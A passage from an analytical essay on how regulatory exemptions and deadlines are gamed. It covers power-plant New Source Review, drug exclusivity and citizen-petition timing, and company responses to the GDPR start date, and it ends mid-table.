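The company wanted EPA to assume that the plant would keep its current operating hours and conditions after the renovation. EPA refused, because under that assumption no like-for-like replacement would ever count as increasing emissions. The recalculation showed a significant increase only in nitrogen oxides. The company therefore did not need a New Source Review permit for sulphur dioxide, provided that its plans to use lower-sulphur coal and better controls became legally binding. The performance standards still applied to the three units.

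### Tons per hour or tons per year

In 1998 EPA began asking utilities about past work at their plants. In November 1999 the Department of Justice sued seven companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over projects going back 15 to 20 years. Bushnell and Wolfram report that the government wanted the plants to install modern controls or close, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The maximum penalty for one violation was about $10 million a year, less than half of what a 500-megawatt plant might save by avoiding the standards. The demand for new controls was therefore probably a more serious threat to a plant of that size than the penalty.

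The companies said they were stunned that replacing steam tubes or turbine blades might now count as a major modification. EPA denied that it had changed its reading of the rule. Each side's account served its own interests, and a company's description of its work as routine doesn't show whether it was gaming the rule or honestly thought the rule treated the work that way.

The government sued Duke Energy in 2000 over changes to its 30 coal units in North and South Carolina. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke had replaced or redesigned 29 boiler-tube assemblies so that the units would last longer and could run more hours each day. The government conceded that the units' maximum hourly emissions had not risen, so its case rested entirely on the extra hours.

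Suppose a boiler emits one ton of a pollutant an hour and breaks down so often that it runs for only 5,000 hours a year. New tubes let it run for 7,000 hours. Its hourly emissions stay the same, but its yearly emissions rise by 2,000 tons. If the rule is based on hourly emissions, the owner can make repairs like this indefinitely without a permit.

Two lower courts ruled for Duke. The appeals court reasoned that Congress had used one definition of "modification" for both programmes, so EPA had to measure emissions by the hour in both. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* (2007). It held that EPA could interpret a shared definition differently in programmes with different purposes, and that the agency's 1980 regulations for New Source Review plainly referred to actual yearly emissions. The exception for longer hours covered a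 plant that simply ran more, but not extra hours made possible by new equipment.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Duke had broken the law. Duke could still try to argue there that EPA had been inconsistent and was retroactively attacking twenty years of accepted practice.

### Did the exemption keep old plants open?

Potts (2007) reported that, more than three decades after the 1970 amendments, only about a quarter of power plants had fully updated pollution controls. Over 60% were wholly exempt from many of the Clean Air Act's requirements. These figures show how long the exemption lasted, but many of those plants might have stayed open without it.

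Bushnell and Wolfram tried to isolate the effect by comparing places where a new plant would need more or less expensive controls. Under the Act, a county whose air fails a national standard is a "non-attainment" area, with tougher rules for new plants. Their model estimates the chance that a generating unit still in service will retire in a given year:

$$h_i(t)=h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1 N_i+\beta_2 N_iS_i+\ldots)$$

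Here *h₀* is the baseline chance of retirement, *N* is 1 if the unit's county is a non-attainment area and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the share of the state's counties that are non-attainment areas. The remaining terms adjust for the unit's age and size and for changes in how heavily the state uses its plants.

Units in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere, even though the exemption alone would have kept them open longer. One possible reason is that a new factory in such a county must offset its emissions, so the owner of an old power plant can close it and sell the right to pollute.

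The effect was weaker where much of the rest of the state also failed the standard, which would make it harder to build a cheap replacement nearby. Bushnell and Wolfram read this as a sign that the exemption prolonged plants' lives. The evidence is indirect, comes from a preliminary draft, and assumes that a replacement would be in the same state. They also cite Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), who found that stricter treatment of new plants raised the average age of equipment between 1969 and 1983 but did not significantly change total emissions.

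Heutel (2010), in *Plant vintages, grandfathering, and environmental policy*, modelled how owners decide when to scrap a boiler and how much to spend on cleaning its emissions. He estimated the model from data on fossil-fuel boilers and simulated tighter standards for new ones. In the simulation, owners invested in fewer new boilers, as critics of the exemption would predict, but emissions didn't rise because coal boilers declined relative to cleaner oil and gas ones. The simulation changes the standard for new boilers, so it can't show how much pollution Congress would have prevented by ending the exemption for old ones.

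There is better evidence that the modification rule discouraged investment. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) compares coal plants before and during the enforcement campaign of 1998 to 2002. Plants that already had scrubbers served as the control group, since they had bought the most expensive equipment and had little to lose from a review. The paper finds that the threat of enforcement reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions.

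The plants with scrubbers were younger and larger, so they are an imperfect control group, although the earlier draft describes several adjustments for age and size. Five years may also be too short to show the effects of neglected equipment. Still, the result only partly supports the coal industry's complaint that enforcement was the greatest barrier to efficiency at existing plants.

One case does fit the complaint closely. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would save fuel and make the units more reliable. An EPA regional administrator ruled that this was a major modification. To comply, the company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its earlier level.

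### The argument against open-ended exemptions

In August 2003 EPA tried to settle the meaning of "routine". According to Bushnell and Wolfram, work would count as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in one year. An owner who spent 19% every year could therefore spend the price of a whole plant in little more than five years and remain exempt. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006.

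The Bush administration argued that a looser policy would help the environment by letting owners modernise. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that it would encourage some useful modernisation, but argue that it would discourage some that would otherwise have happened. An owner who can keep renewing an exempt plant has less reason to replace it with a clean one. They conclude that an exemption without significant limits creates bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify it. The owner of a plant built in 1965 could fairly ask for time to recover the original investment, but that is a weak argument for exempting a boiler with many parts bought in 1995.

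The main argument for the exemption is that fitting controls to every plant in 1970 would have been very expensive, and some plants had only a few years left. That is a good reason to give existing plants extra time, but, as Shavell pointed out, it is weaker when the owner is renovating anyway. At Port Washington, the company planned to shut each unit for nine months. The judges thought it important how easily the company could have added controls during the shutdowns, but they had no evidence about this.

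Congress also reached the old plants through its 1990 amendments, which created a market in sulphur dioxide allowances. The market covered mainly large coal plants in the late 1990s and all major generators from 2000. A plant of any age that emitted more had to buy more allowances or had fewer to sell. This reduced the advantage of old plants without anyone having to decide what counted as a modification, but it came two decades after the exemption and applied only to sulphur dioxide.

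American power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides each fell by two-thirds between 2005 and 2015, and many coal plants closed. Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*, attribute nearly all the loss of profitability behind those closures to electricity consumption and natural gas prices. So the old plants eventually closed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the modification rule.

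### A contested word and no end date

EPA examined the Port Washington project before work began only because Wisconsin law required the company to seek the state's approval, and state officials consulted the agency. If nobody outside the company checks the plans first, regulators may challenge the work too late. Commonwealth Edison modified plants in Illinois without permits and then sold them. The government sued in 2009, a decade after the work was finished, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim as untimely in *United States v. Midwest Generation, LLC* (2013). The effect of an exemption that ends with a significant change, as some in the EU's AI Act do, therefore depends on who decides whether a change is significant, and when.

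A fixed end date for the exemption would have made the meaning of "routine" matter less. Suppose the exemption saves a plant $25 million a year and the discount rate is 5%. Persuading a court that an overhaul was routine is worth about $384 million if the plant has thirty years left to run, but only about $68 million if the exemption ends in three years. Few owners would spend heavily to prolong the life of a plant that must soon meet the new standards anyway.

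In October 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have made existing units meet New Source Review within ten years. *Billboards and Big Utilities*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, records that Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced another bill that month to end the exemption. Congress passed neither bill.

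## How have drug companies used exclusivity clocks?

In American drug law, several periods of protection start when a company files a lawsuit, launches a product or wins an approval. The company that benefits often chooses the start date, and Congress has changed the rules for some of these periods after companies used them to delay competitors.

A patent lets its owner stop others from selling an invention until the patent expires. Regulatory exclusivity is a separate protection that bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving certain competing products for a set period, even if no patent blocks them. FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity* (2017) explains that, since the Hatch-Waxman Amendments of 1984, a company that wants to sell a generic, which is a copy of an approved drug, does not have to repeat the original clinical trials. Instead, it relies on FDA's finding that the brand-name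 drug is safe and effective, and shows that its copy is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate.

Most generics eventually sell for 80% to 85% less than the original drug, so even a short delay in generic competition can be worth a great deal to the original's maker. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug with American sales of $7.9 billion in 2014. Delaying a price cut of only 10% by three months would have been worth $198 million, while obtaining the delay may cost little more than lawyers' fees.

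| Clock | What starts it | Who controls that event |
|---|---|---|
| 30-month stay of a generic's approval | A patent suit, after notice of a challenge | The brand company, which decides whether to sue |
| 180 days of exclusivity for the first generic | The first generic company's launch | The first generic company |
| FDA's deadline for answering a petition | The filing of the petition | The petitioner, usually a brand company |
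| Three years of exclusivity for a changed drug | FDA's approval of the change | Partly the brand company, which decides when to apply |
| Medicare price negotiation | FDA's first approval of the drug | Partly the brand company, which decides when to apply |

### A second lawsuit, a second 30 months

Brand companies list their patents in the Orange Book, FDA's public register of approved drugs. A generic company that wants to enter before a listed patent expires must certify that the patent is invalid, unenforceable or not infringed by its copy, and must notify the brand company. If the brand company sues within 45 days, FDA generally has to withhold approval for 30 months from the notice. This stay ends sooner if the patent expires or a court rules for the generic company, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *FTC Report Recommends Changes in Hatch-Waxman Law*. The brand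 company gets the stay without having to persuade a judge that it is likely to win.

Before the law changed in 2003, a brand company could repeat the delay by listing another patent. Suppose a generic company's notice arrived on 1 February 1999 and the brand company sued, which delayed approval until 1 August 2001. In June 2001 the brand company listed a new patent, so the generic company had to certify again. The second notice arrived on 1 July, and a second suit delayed approval until 1 January 2004, almost five years after the first notice.

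The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, studied the listing of patents after a generic application. In testimony to Congress, the FTC (2002) said the practice had emerged since 1998 and identified eight instances. The FTC also brought a case against Bristol, the maker of the anxiety drug BuSpar and the cancer drugs Taxol and Platinol. The complaint alleged that Bristol listed patents when it knew that generic companies were preparing to enter the market, as FindLaw's *FTC Brushes Off Bristol's Attempt to Scrub Generic Competition* reports. Bristol settled, so those remain allegations.

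A company may list a patent late for a legitimate reason, since the patent office can take years to grant a patent and may do so after a generic company has applied. The lawsuits were not all hopeless either. Generic companies prevailed in 73% of the patent litigation that the FTC examined, but not in the rest. Still, the stay was just as long for a weak patent as for a strong one, so a company had reason to list every patent it could.

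The FTC recommended allowing only one stay per drug for each generic application. In 2003, Congress adopted a cut-off with much the same effect. A patent listed after the generic company applies no longer triggers a stay. The brand company can still sue over that patent, but it has to ask a judge to keep the generic off the market. The cut-off works because the brand company does not control when the generic company applies. It does not stop a brand company from listing many patents before the first generic application arrives.

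### The launch that starts the first generic's 180 days

Challenging a patent is expensive, and a successful challenge helps every other generic company, so Hatch-Waxman rewards the first company to submit a substantially complete application that challenges a patent. FDA cannot approve later applications that also challenge a patent until 180 days after the first company starts selling. During that time, the brand company can keep selling its drug and can also sell it without the brand name, as an "authorised generic".

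The reward encourages companies to race to file. A company may not submit its challenge before the first working day after the patent appears in the Orange Book, and FDA notes that several companies often file on that day. They all count as first, whatever time they file, and share one 180-day period of exclusivity. A company that files a day after them gets no share. The period begins when any of the first filers launches, so one that launches 30 days after the first launch has only 150 days left.

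Companies have more freedom in timing the launch than the filing. If the first generic company puts off its launch, the 180 days do not start and the later companies keep waiting. A brand company can therefore hold back the later companies by settling with only the first. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) describes settlements in which brand companies paid generic companies to stay off the market. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that such payments can violate antitrust law.

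Many settlements raise no such concern. If a patent has ten years left and each side has an even chance of winning, an agreement that lets the generic enter after five years gives patients about the same wait, on average, as a trial would. A payment to the generic company is suspicious because it suggests that the brand company bought more delay than it could expect from a trial.

Congress responded in 2003 with rules under which a first applicant can forfeit its exclusivity. The main one sets a deadline for launching:

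$$L=\max\{\min(A+75\text{ days},\;S+30\text{ months}),\;E+75\text{ days}\}$$

*S* is the date the first applicant submitted its application, and *A* is the date FDA approved it. *E* is usually the date of a court decision, no longer open to ordinary appeal, that the patent is invalid or not infringed. The decision can come in a case involving any generic applicant with tentative approval, which FDA gives when only patents or exclusivity stand in the way. If the first applicant qualified by challenging several patents, such an event must occur for each one.

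FDA's guidance illustrates the rule with an example that also shows how the clock can block later generics. Alder, a fictional company, submits the first challenge on 1 June 2009, gets tentative approval in 2011 and receives final approval on 20 December 2012. Its competitor Birch could be approved the same day if not for Alder's exclusivity. But Alder has settled with the brand company and agreed not to launch until 1 January 2016.

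The first part of the formula gives 1 December 2011, 30 months after Alder's submission, and that date has already passed. But without a court decision there is no second date to compare it with, so FDA does not treat the exclusivity as forfeited. Alder launches as agreed on 1 January 2016, and FDA can approve Birch on 29 June. By then, Birch has waited more than three and a half years because of an exclusivity period that nominally lasts 180 days.

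If Birch wins a final court decision on 1 January 2013, Alder must launch by 17 March or lose its exclusivity. If Alder launches on 17 March, FDA can approve Birch on 13 September. If Alder misses the deadline, FDA can approve Birch at once.

The brand company has no reason to give Birch that chance. It can decline to sue, so that Birch has to bring its own case to get a ruling. It can also settle with Birch, since a settlement triggers the deadline only if the court's order includes a finding that the patent is invalid or not infringed. Even if Birch wins, it gets no exclusivity of its own, because a forfeited period does not pass to the next applicant, so Birch would pay for a lawsuit that also benefits every other generic company waiting behind Alder.

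Other forfeiture rules help only in some cases. A first applicant loses its exclusivity if it fails to get tentative or final approval within 30 months, unless a change or review of FDA's requirements contributed to the failure. This rule takes exclusivity from applicants whose products aren't ready, but not from those that have approval and choose to wait. The law also extends the 30 months if a petition delayed the approval, so a brand company cannot use a petition to make the first applicant miss the deadline.

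A first applicant also forfeits its exclusivity if its agreement with a competitor violates antitrust law. But the FTC or the Attorney General must first bring a case and obtain a final decision, which can take years. As of January 2017, FDA had never found a forfeiture on this ground. The launch deadline has had some effect. Pink Sheet's *Why Did Suboxone ANDA Applicant Forfeit 180-Day Exclusivity?* reports that FDA applied it to a generic version of Suboxone film, an addiction treatment.

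FDA closed another loophole by interpreting the law broadly. It counts a first applicant's sale of the brand-name drug or an authorised generic as a launch, which starts the clock. If only sales of the applicant's own generic counted, the applicant could sell the brand company's product under a deal and keep competitors waiting until the patent expired.

A more thorough reform would stop the first applicant from controlling when the clock starts. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Gives Directions On Navigating Generic 180-Day Exclusivity Maze* mentions a proposal in a budget request under President Trump to start the 180 days when a second generic application is ready for approval. In the example, the period would have started on 20 December 2012 and ended in June 2013, whatever Alder had agreed with the brand company. But a first applicant with a real reason to wait, such as an unfinished patent case,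 could lose its exclusivity before it was able to launch.

### Petitions filed as generics approach

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking FDA to take or withhold an action, such as requiring more tests from a generic company. FDA has to consider the request, and a brand company may gain time if officials postpone the generic's approval until they have answered.

Congress tried to limit such delay in 2007. Under section 505(q) of the drug law, FDA may not delay a pending generic application because of a petition unless public health requires it. FDA originally had 180 days to answer a petition, and Congress shortened this to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must certify that they didn't intentionally delay filing. FDA can summarily deny a petition that was submitted primarily to cause delay and raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

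Carrier and Minniti examined the 124 petitions of this kind filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand companies were 108 of the 118 petitioners they counted (92%). FDA made 109 substantive decisions, denying 100 petitions (92%) and granting nine. The denial rate depends partly on judgment, because FDA partly granted and partly denied 23 petitions, of which Carrier and Minniti counted 17 as denials in substance and six as grants.

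The petitions concerned 129 brand-name drug applications. For 50 of these, a petition came within six months of the expiry of a patent or regulatory exclusivity, and FDA denied the petition in 49 of those 50 cases. But a drug can have many expiry dates, so some petitions will fall near one by chance. The dates also don't necessarily show when a generic was about to enter the market.

*Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition*, by Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi, summarises a study by Feldman, Wang and their co-authors of 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic. The study had approval dates for 158 of these, and 33 of the 158 (21%) arrived no more than six months before the FDA approved the generic. Generic applications took about four years on average, so if companies had spread their petitions evenly over that time, only about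 one in eight would have arrived in the last six months.

The pattern became stronger after the 2007 reform. Of 89 later petitions, 24% came within six months of approval and 46% within a year. Feldman and colleagues read this as evidence of last-ditch attempts at delay. They rely on Carrier's work for denial rates, including the 92% figure.

FDA's six-month deadline for answering petitions could produce some of that clustering. If the agency tends to approve the generic at about the time it answers, the petition and the approval will be close together whether or not the petition delayed the approval. In Carrier and Minniti's sample, FDA approved six generics on the day it denied a petition against them, and 17 more within a month. Ten of those 17 were versions of one drug, Seroquel. A federal appeals court has held that answering a petition and approving the generic on the same day does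 not by itself make the petition a sham.

High denial rates are also weak evidence of bad faith. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* finds that FDA denied 87.3% of petitions from individuals, non-profit groups and other government bodies between 2001 and 2013. Most of those petitioners had no competing drug to protect. Some company petitions were useful. In 2011 FDA agreed with two companies that makers of the painkiller oxycodone should meet limits on potentially harmful impurities, a problem the agency had worked on since 2002.

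Purdue petitioned FDA on 16 July 2012 against a generic version of its painkiller OxyContin. It filed a second petition on the same subject in late August and withdrew the first in October. FDA had 150 days to answer each petition, but it denied the second 191 days after receiving the first, so filing again in effect gained Purdue 41 more days of review. Teva filed eight petitions about generic versions of its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone. FDA denied the last one 15 days after Teva filed it and approved a generic the same day, so that petition can hardly have delayed the generic much.

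FDA's annual reports up to fiscal 2015, summarised by Carrier and Minniti, attribute delayed approvals to only six petitions, which held up eight generic products for between 9 and 138 days. The agency defines delay narrowly, so its count may miss approvals that officials informally held back while they prepared an answer to a petition. The true amount of delay is probably higher, but the timing studies don't show by how much.

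The number of petitions has since dropped sharply. FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* records only four new petitions and no delayed approvals in fiscal 2023, when the agency approved 782 generic applications. FDA had resolved 21 petitions in 2018. It suggests that its September 2019 guidance may have contributed to the drop. In that guidance, FDA explained how it would identify petitions meant mainly to delay a generic and said it would refer them to the FTC. Carrier, in *The Innovation/Access Tradeoff, Part 1000*, supports going further with the proposed Stop STALLING Act, which would strengthen the FTC's power to act against sham petitions.

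### Switching patients before the generic arrives

A brand company can also let a generic arrive on time but switch most patients to a new version of the drug first. Lawyers call this product hopping. For example, the company might replace its capsule with a tablet, or introduce an extended-release version that patients take less often, and persuade doctors to prescribe the new version.

The timing matters because pharmacists can replace a brand-name drug only with an equivalent generic, and a generic capsule isn't equivalent to a new tablet. Every American state allows this substitution unless the doctor objects, and some states require it. If a drug has a million prescriptions a year and the company moves 800,000 of them to the tablet before the generic capsule arrives, pharmacists can substitute the generic for only the remaining 200,000. A company that introduces its tablet a year after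 the generic has to win back patients who already have a much cheaper drug.

Carrier and Minniti explain that companies often stop promoting the old version of a drug, and that patients who switch to the new one rarely return. A settlement can make the switch easier. If the generic company agrees to wait three years, the brand company can use that time to move its patients, and most of the market is gone by the time the generic enters.

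A new version of a drug can also get its own three years of exclusivity if its approval depended on new clinical studies that the applicant ran or sponsored, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks to Clarify 3 Year Exclusivity With New Guidance*. The company can therefore time both the switch and the start of the new protected period around the expiry of the old one. FDA published draft guidance on the three-year exclusivity rules in March 2026.

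The reforms of 2003 and 2007 did not address product hopping, so challenges to it rely largely on antitrust law. In 2015, in New York State's case against Actavis, a federal appeals court described the tactic as a way for a monopolist to prolong its patent exclusivity through successive products. Judges have difficulty distinguishing the tactic from legitimate improvement, because a new version may be better for patients. An extended-release pill helps someone who forgets the second daily dose, even if the company timed its launch to hurt a competitor. Withdrawing the old version is more suspicious than promoting the new one, because patients can no longer choose between them.

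### When the first approval starts the price clock

The newest clock limits how long a company can charge an unrestricted price to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Medicare negotiates the prices of selected drugs that it spends heavily on. A small-molecule drug, usually a pill, becomes eligible for selection seven years after FDA first approves it, and a biologic, a more complex drug made in living cells, after eleven years. *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), by the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry research body, gives the same periods. The negotiated price takes effect about two years after selection, so *The Impact of Price Setting at 9 Years on Small Molecule Innovation* (Philipson, Ling and Chang, 2023) models a limit nine years after approval.

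Approving a drug for another disease does not restart the clock. Congress made an exception for rare diseases in its July 2025 budget law. Starting with the prices that take effect in 2028, years when a drug is approved only for rare diseases no longer count. For other drugs, a company may gain by delaying approval for a small first use until a larger one is ready.

Suppose a pill could win approval at the start of 2027 for a small group of patients with advanced cancer, with sales of $100 million a year. Whether or not the company launches then, approval for a much larger group will follow in 2030 and bring total sales to $1.1 billion a year. The negotiated price applies from 2036 if the company launches in 2027, or from 2039 if it waits until 2030. Assume that negotiation cuts revenue by 40%, or $440 million a year, and that the discount rate is 10%.

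If the company waits, it gives up three years of small sales, with a present value of $249 million, but avoids three years of the lower price, worth $464 million. It gains $215 million, and patients with advanced cancer go without the drug for three years. But if generics will arrive at the start of 2037, waiting avoids only one year of the lower price, worth $170 million, and the company does better by launching early. The incentive to wait is therefore strongest for drugs with long-lasting patents and a small first use.

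An incentive is not evidence that companies have acted on it. IQVIA Institute's *Impacts of the Proliferation of Innovation* (2026) argues that companies may slow or stop developing further uses after a drug's first approval. Philipson and colleagues predict effects with a model. Companies' own warnings also need some discounting, because the companies would profit if Congress lengthened the period.

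NPC counted trials that started between July 2014 and June 2025. The monthly average for industry-funded trials fell from 144.2 before the Act to 91.5 afterwards, a drop of 36.6%, while government-funded trials fell by 28.3%. After allowing for earlier trends, NPC found a significant change only in industry-funded trials, which fell immediately by 11.9 a month and then by a further 1.4 each month.

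The way NPC selected the trials could explain much of this fall. It included only trials of drugs approved by March 2026. A drug in a 2015 trial had about eleven years to win approval, while a drug in an early 2025 trial had only about one, unless it was already on the market. Many experimental drugs in trials in 2025 may win approval later, but they are missing from the sample, so the count would tend to fall towards the end even if companies had changed nothing. Government-funded trials don't correct for this if more of them test drugs already on the market.

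NPC's comparison of cancer drugs is more informative, since the selection affects both types of drug. Trials of small molecules fell by 40.7% and trials of biologics by 36.3%. NPC estimates that the shorter clock for small molecules was associated with 3.4 fewer trials a month, about a sixth of their average over the whole period. That fits the incentive, though NPC says its findings are not causal. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Postapproval Cancer Trials Fell After Inflation Reduction Act* reports a similar result, but from an earlier paper by the same NPC researchers, so it adds little independent support. NPC also discusses a contrary January 2026 study by Kang and colleagues, which found stable trial activity overall but fewer new trials by manufacturers whose drugs were subject to negotiation.

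None of these counts shows that a company delayed a first approval or changed the order in which it sought approval for different diseases. Fewer trials may mean that companies dropped some uses. Trial schedules also produce gaps between approvals that have nothing to do with the Act. Companies often test a cancer drug first in patients who have run out of other treatments, and trials in earlier disease take longer because the patients live longer. A better test would compare, for each drug, the company's plans from before August 2022 with the order in which it later applied for approvals. Strategic reordering is a plausible response to the Act, but until someone does that comparison, there is no good evidence of how often it happens.

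Congress could remove the incentive by starting a separate clock for each use. But a company could then keep setting its own prices for longer by winning approval for a minor new use shortly before the old period ended. Companies can already use timing in a similar way by launching a new tablet before the generic capsule arrives.

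## What did companies do before and after the GDPR took effect?

A truck bought before the 2007 emission standard stayed exempt for its whole working life. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, offered no comparable reward for acting early. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. Companies were expected to use the time in between to bring existing data processing into line (Recital 171, in the preamble), so there was no general exemption for that processing. Regulators could impose fines from the day the GDPR applied, whereas the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could enforce them.

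Suppose a shop compiled a customer database in 2017 and was still using it for advertising in June 2018. The GDPR covered that use just as it covered the use of a database compiled in June. Compiling the database early gave the shop no exemption, so rushing to do so before the rules applied would not have been worthwhile, even at little cost.

Conduct that ended before the GDPR took effect still fell under the old, much lower fines. International groups could also change which of their companies was responsible for users' data. That could affect whether the GDPR applied, or which regulator enforced it.

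### Facebook's new contract for 1.5 billion users

The GDPR covers processing by a company's European establishment even if the users live outside Europe. Until spring 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with the company's Irish headquarters. Almost 1.9 billion people would therefore have come under the new law, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach*.

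In April, Facebook confirmed that shortly before 25 May it would move 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its main offices in California, leaving only European users with the Irish company. Benton Institute's *Facebook moves 1.5 billion users out of reach* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had promised to apply the spirit of the law worldwide.

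This change wasn't front-loading in the usual sense, because no exemption depended on making it by 25 May. Facebook could have rewritten its terms of service a year later. But its users in Asia or Latin America would have had GDPR rights in the meantime, and Facebook would have risked fines of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue over their data.

The new law very likely played some part in the timing. PJ Media's *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach* quotes Reuters' conclusion that Facebook was keen to reduce its exposure. That is a reasonable inference, but Facebook had confirmed only the change, not the motive. It is also debatable whether the change defeated the law's purpose. EU legislators mainly wanted to protect people in Europe, and a user in Brazil would have gained the same rights only because Facebook ran its foreign business from Ireland.

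### Google Ireland takes over a day after the fine

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that operates across the EU can deal mainly with one national regulator, in the country of its main establishment. The company qualifies only if it has an establishment in the EU that actually makes the decisions about personal data.

On 25 and 28 May 2018, two campaign groups, None of Your Business (noyb) and La Quadrature du Net, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, about how Google justified using people's data for personalised advertising. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, republished CNIL's account of the case as *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019). According to that account, CNIL asked the other regulators on 1 June whether one of them should lead. In August the Irish regulator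 said publicly that it was not Google's lead authority, because Google's Irish company had no power to decide how Google processed data.

On 12 December 2018, with the French case well advanced, Google announced in *Some changes to our service model in Europe* (Rooney, 2018) that Google Ireland would become legally responsible for users' data on 22 January 2019. The French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €50 million on 21 January, the day before the change.

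Google argued in its appeal that the case had always belonged to the Irish regulator. The Council of State (2020), France's highest administrative court, disagreed. It looked at where Google made its decisions on the date of the fine, and found that Google's Irish company received its new responsibilities only the day after.

Covington's *Google fined EUR 50 million in France for GDPR violation* (2019) suggests that CNIL used the window between May and January to act. If so, the regulator, not Google, took advantage of the timing. But CNIL postponed its hearing from 10 to 15 January at Google's request, so it was not simply rushing.

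Rooney said Google made the change because of the one-stop shop, which lets a company deal with a single lead regulator. That aim is lawful, and the GDPR encourages it. Nothing on record shows that Google meant to escape the French case, and a company planning to exploit the application date would presumably have moved before May 2018.

The choice of regulator can still be valuable. noyb reported in *€50 million fine for Google confirmed by French Court* that CNIL issued its report within five months, while the Irish regulator took more than 18 months over complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. As a complainant, noyb had an interest in the comparison. But moving to Ireland did not guarantee lenient treatment. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) point out in *Privacy & market concentration* that Ireland later imposed large fines on Facebook.

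### Old conduct, old fines

In October 2018, five months after the GDPR took effect, the British regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over the data that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. This was the maximum under the law in force at the time of the conduct, according to the regulator's statement in *ICO issues maximum £500,000 fine to Facebook*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2018). *Facebook*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, quotes the regulator as saying that a higher penalty would have been reasonable without the limit. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of yearly revenue, so a company with revenue of £10 billion could be fined £400 million, 800 times the old maximum.

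Facebook saved a great deal because its conduct predated the GDPR, but there is no sign that it planned this. Decision Marketing's *Facebook finally hit with maximum £500,000 data fine* dates the unfair processing to between 2007 and 2014, before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. Facebook later agreed to pay without admitting liability, according to ITPro's *Facebook agrees to pay £500,000 ICO fine*. The credit agency Equifax also received the old maximum in 2018, for a 2017 cyberattack whose timing it didn't choose.

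French fines also jumped. Dechert's *French Regulator Imposes the Highest GDPR Fine to Date on Google* (2019) contrasts Google's €50 million fine with CNIL's previous record, a €400,000 fine on Uber in December 2018 for a data breach before the GDPR applied. The two cases involved different conduct, so the change in law accounts for only part of the gap. CNIL also stressed that Google's violations were continuing. If a company continues an old practice after the GDPR's start date, the old maximum no longer limits its fine.

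A company could in theory rush a one-off disclosure of data before the GDPR took effect to keep the lower maximum fine. Neither the Facebook nor the Uber case is evidence that any company did this.

### Half the websites waited until the last month

Most companies had no international structure to rearrange and only had to decide when to comply. Websites that depend on advertising had a reason to wait. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that the price of an ad falls by about half without cookies (small files stored in the visitor's browser) that identify the visitor. A site earning €20,000 a month from ads that use these cookies would lose about €60,000 by giving them up six months early.

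Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 EU member states, 6,759 in total. They scanned the sites at least monthly from January to October 2018 and retrieved older privacy policies from the Internet Archive. Half of the sites changed their policy in the month before 25 May. More than 60% had made no change in 2016 or 2017, although that figure comes from archived policies for only about 800 sites a year.

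Between January and just after the deadline, the share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5%, and the share showing a cookie notice rose from 46.1% to 62.1%. Progress then nearly stopped, and the share with a cookie notice rose by only 1.1 percentage points between June and November.

Updating a policy in May 2018 was last-minute but lawful, while some sites were late. Between the end of May and the end of June, 118 sites updated policies they had not touched since early 2016. Another 931 sites, about 14% of the sample, had no policy in January and still had none at the end of May. Degeling and colleagues consider these sites in breach of the transparency rules, though they note that some owners may have abandoned their sites.

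Tracking changed much less than the paperwork did. Degeling and colleagues found that sites used an average of 3.5 third-party tracking services in January, with no significant change by June. Only 37 sites had started waiting for visitors' explicit consent before tracking them.

### The trackers that went away and came back

Johnson and colleagues did find a change, with a study designed to catch one at the deadline. They scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that made their browser appear to be in France. They counted each site's technology vendors, meaning outside companies that supply services such as ads, videos or visitor statistics. Their basic model compares each site with itself:

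$$y_{it}=\mu+\theta_i+\lambda_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of vendors on site *i* in week *t*, *μ* is the average just before the deadline, *θ* is the site's usual difference from that average, and *ε* is the remaining error. The result of interest is *λ*, the average change since the deadline.

The average site had 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it. About three-quarters of that drop had happened by the scan of 25 to 28 May. By December the average had returned to its pre-deadline level.

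| Type of vendor | Average per site before | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
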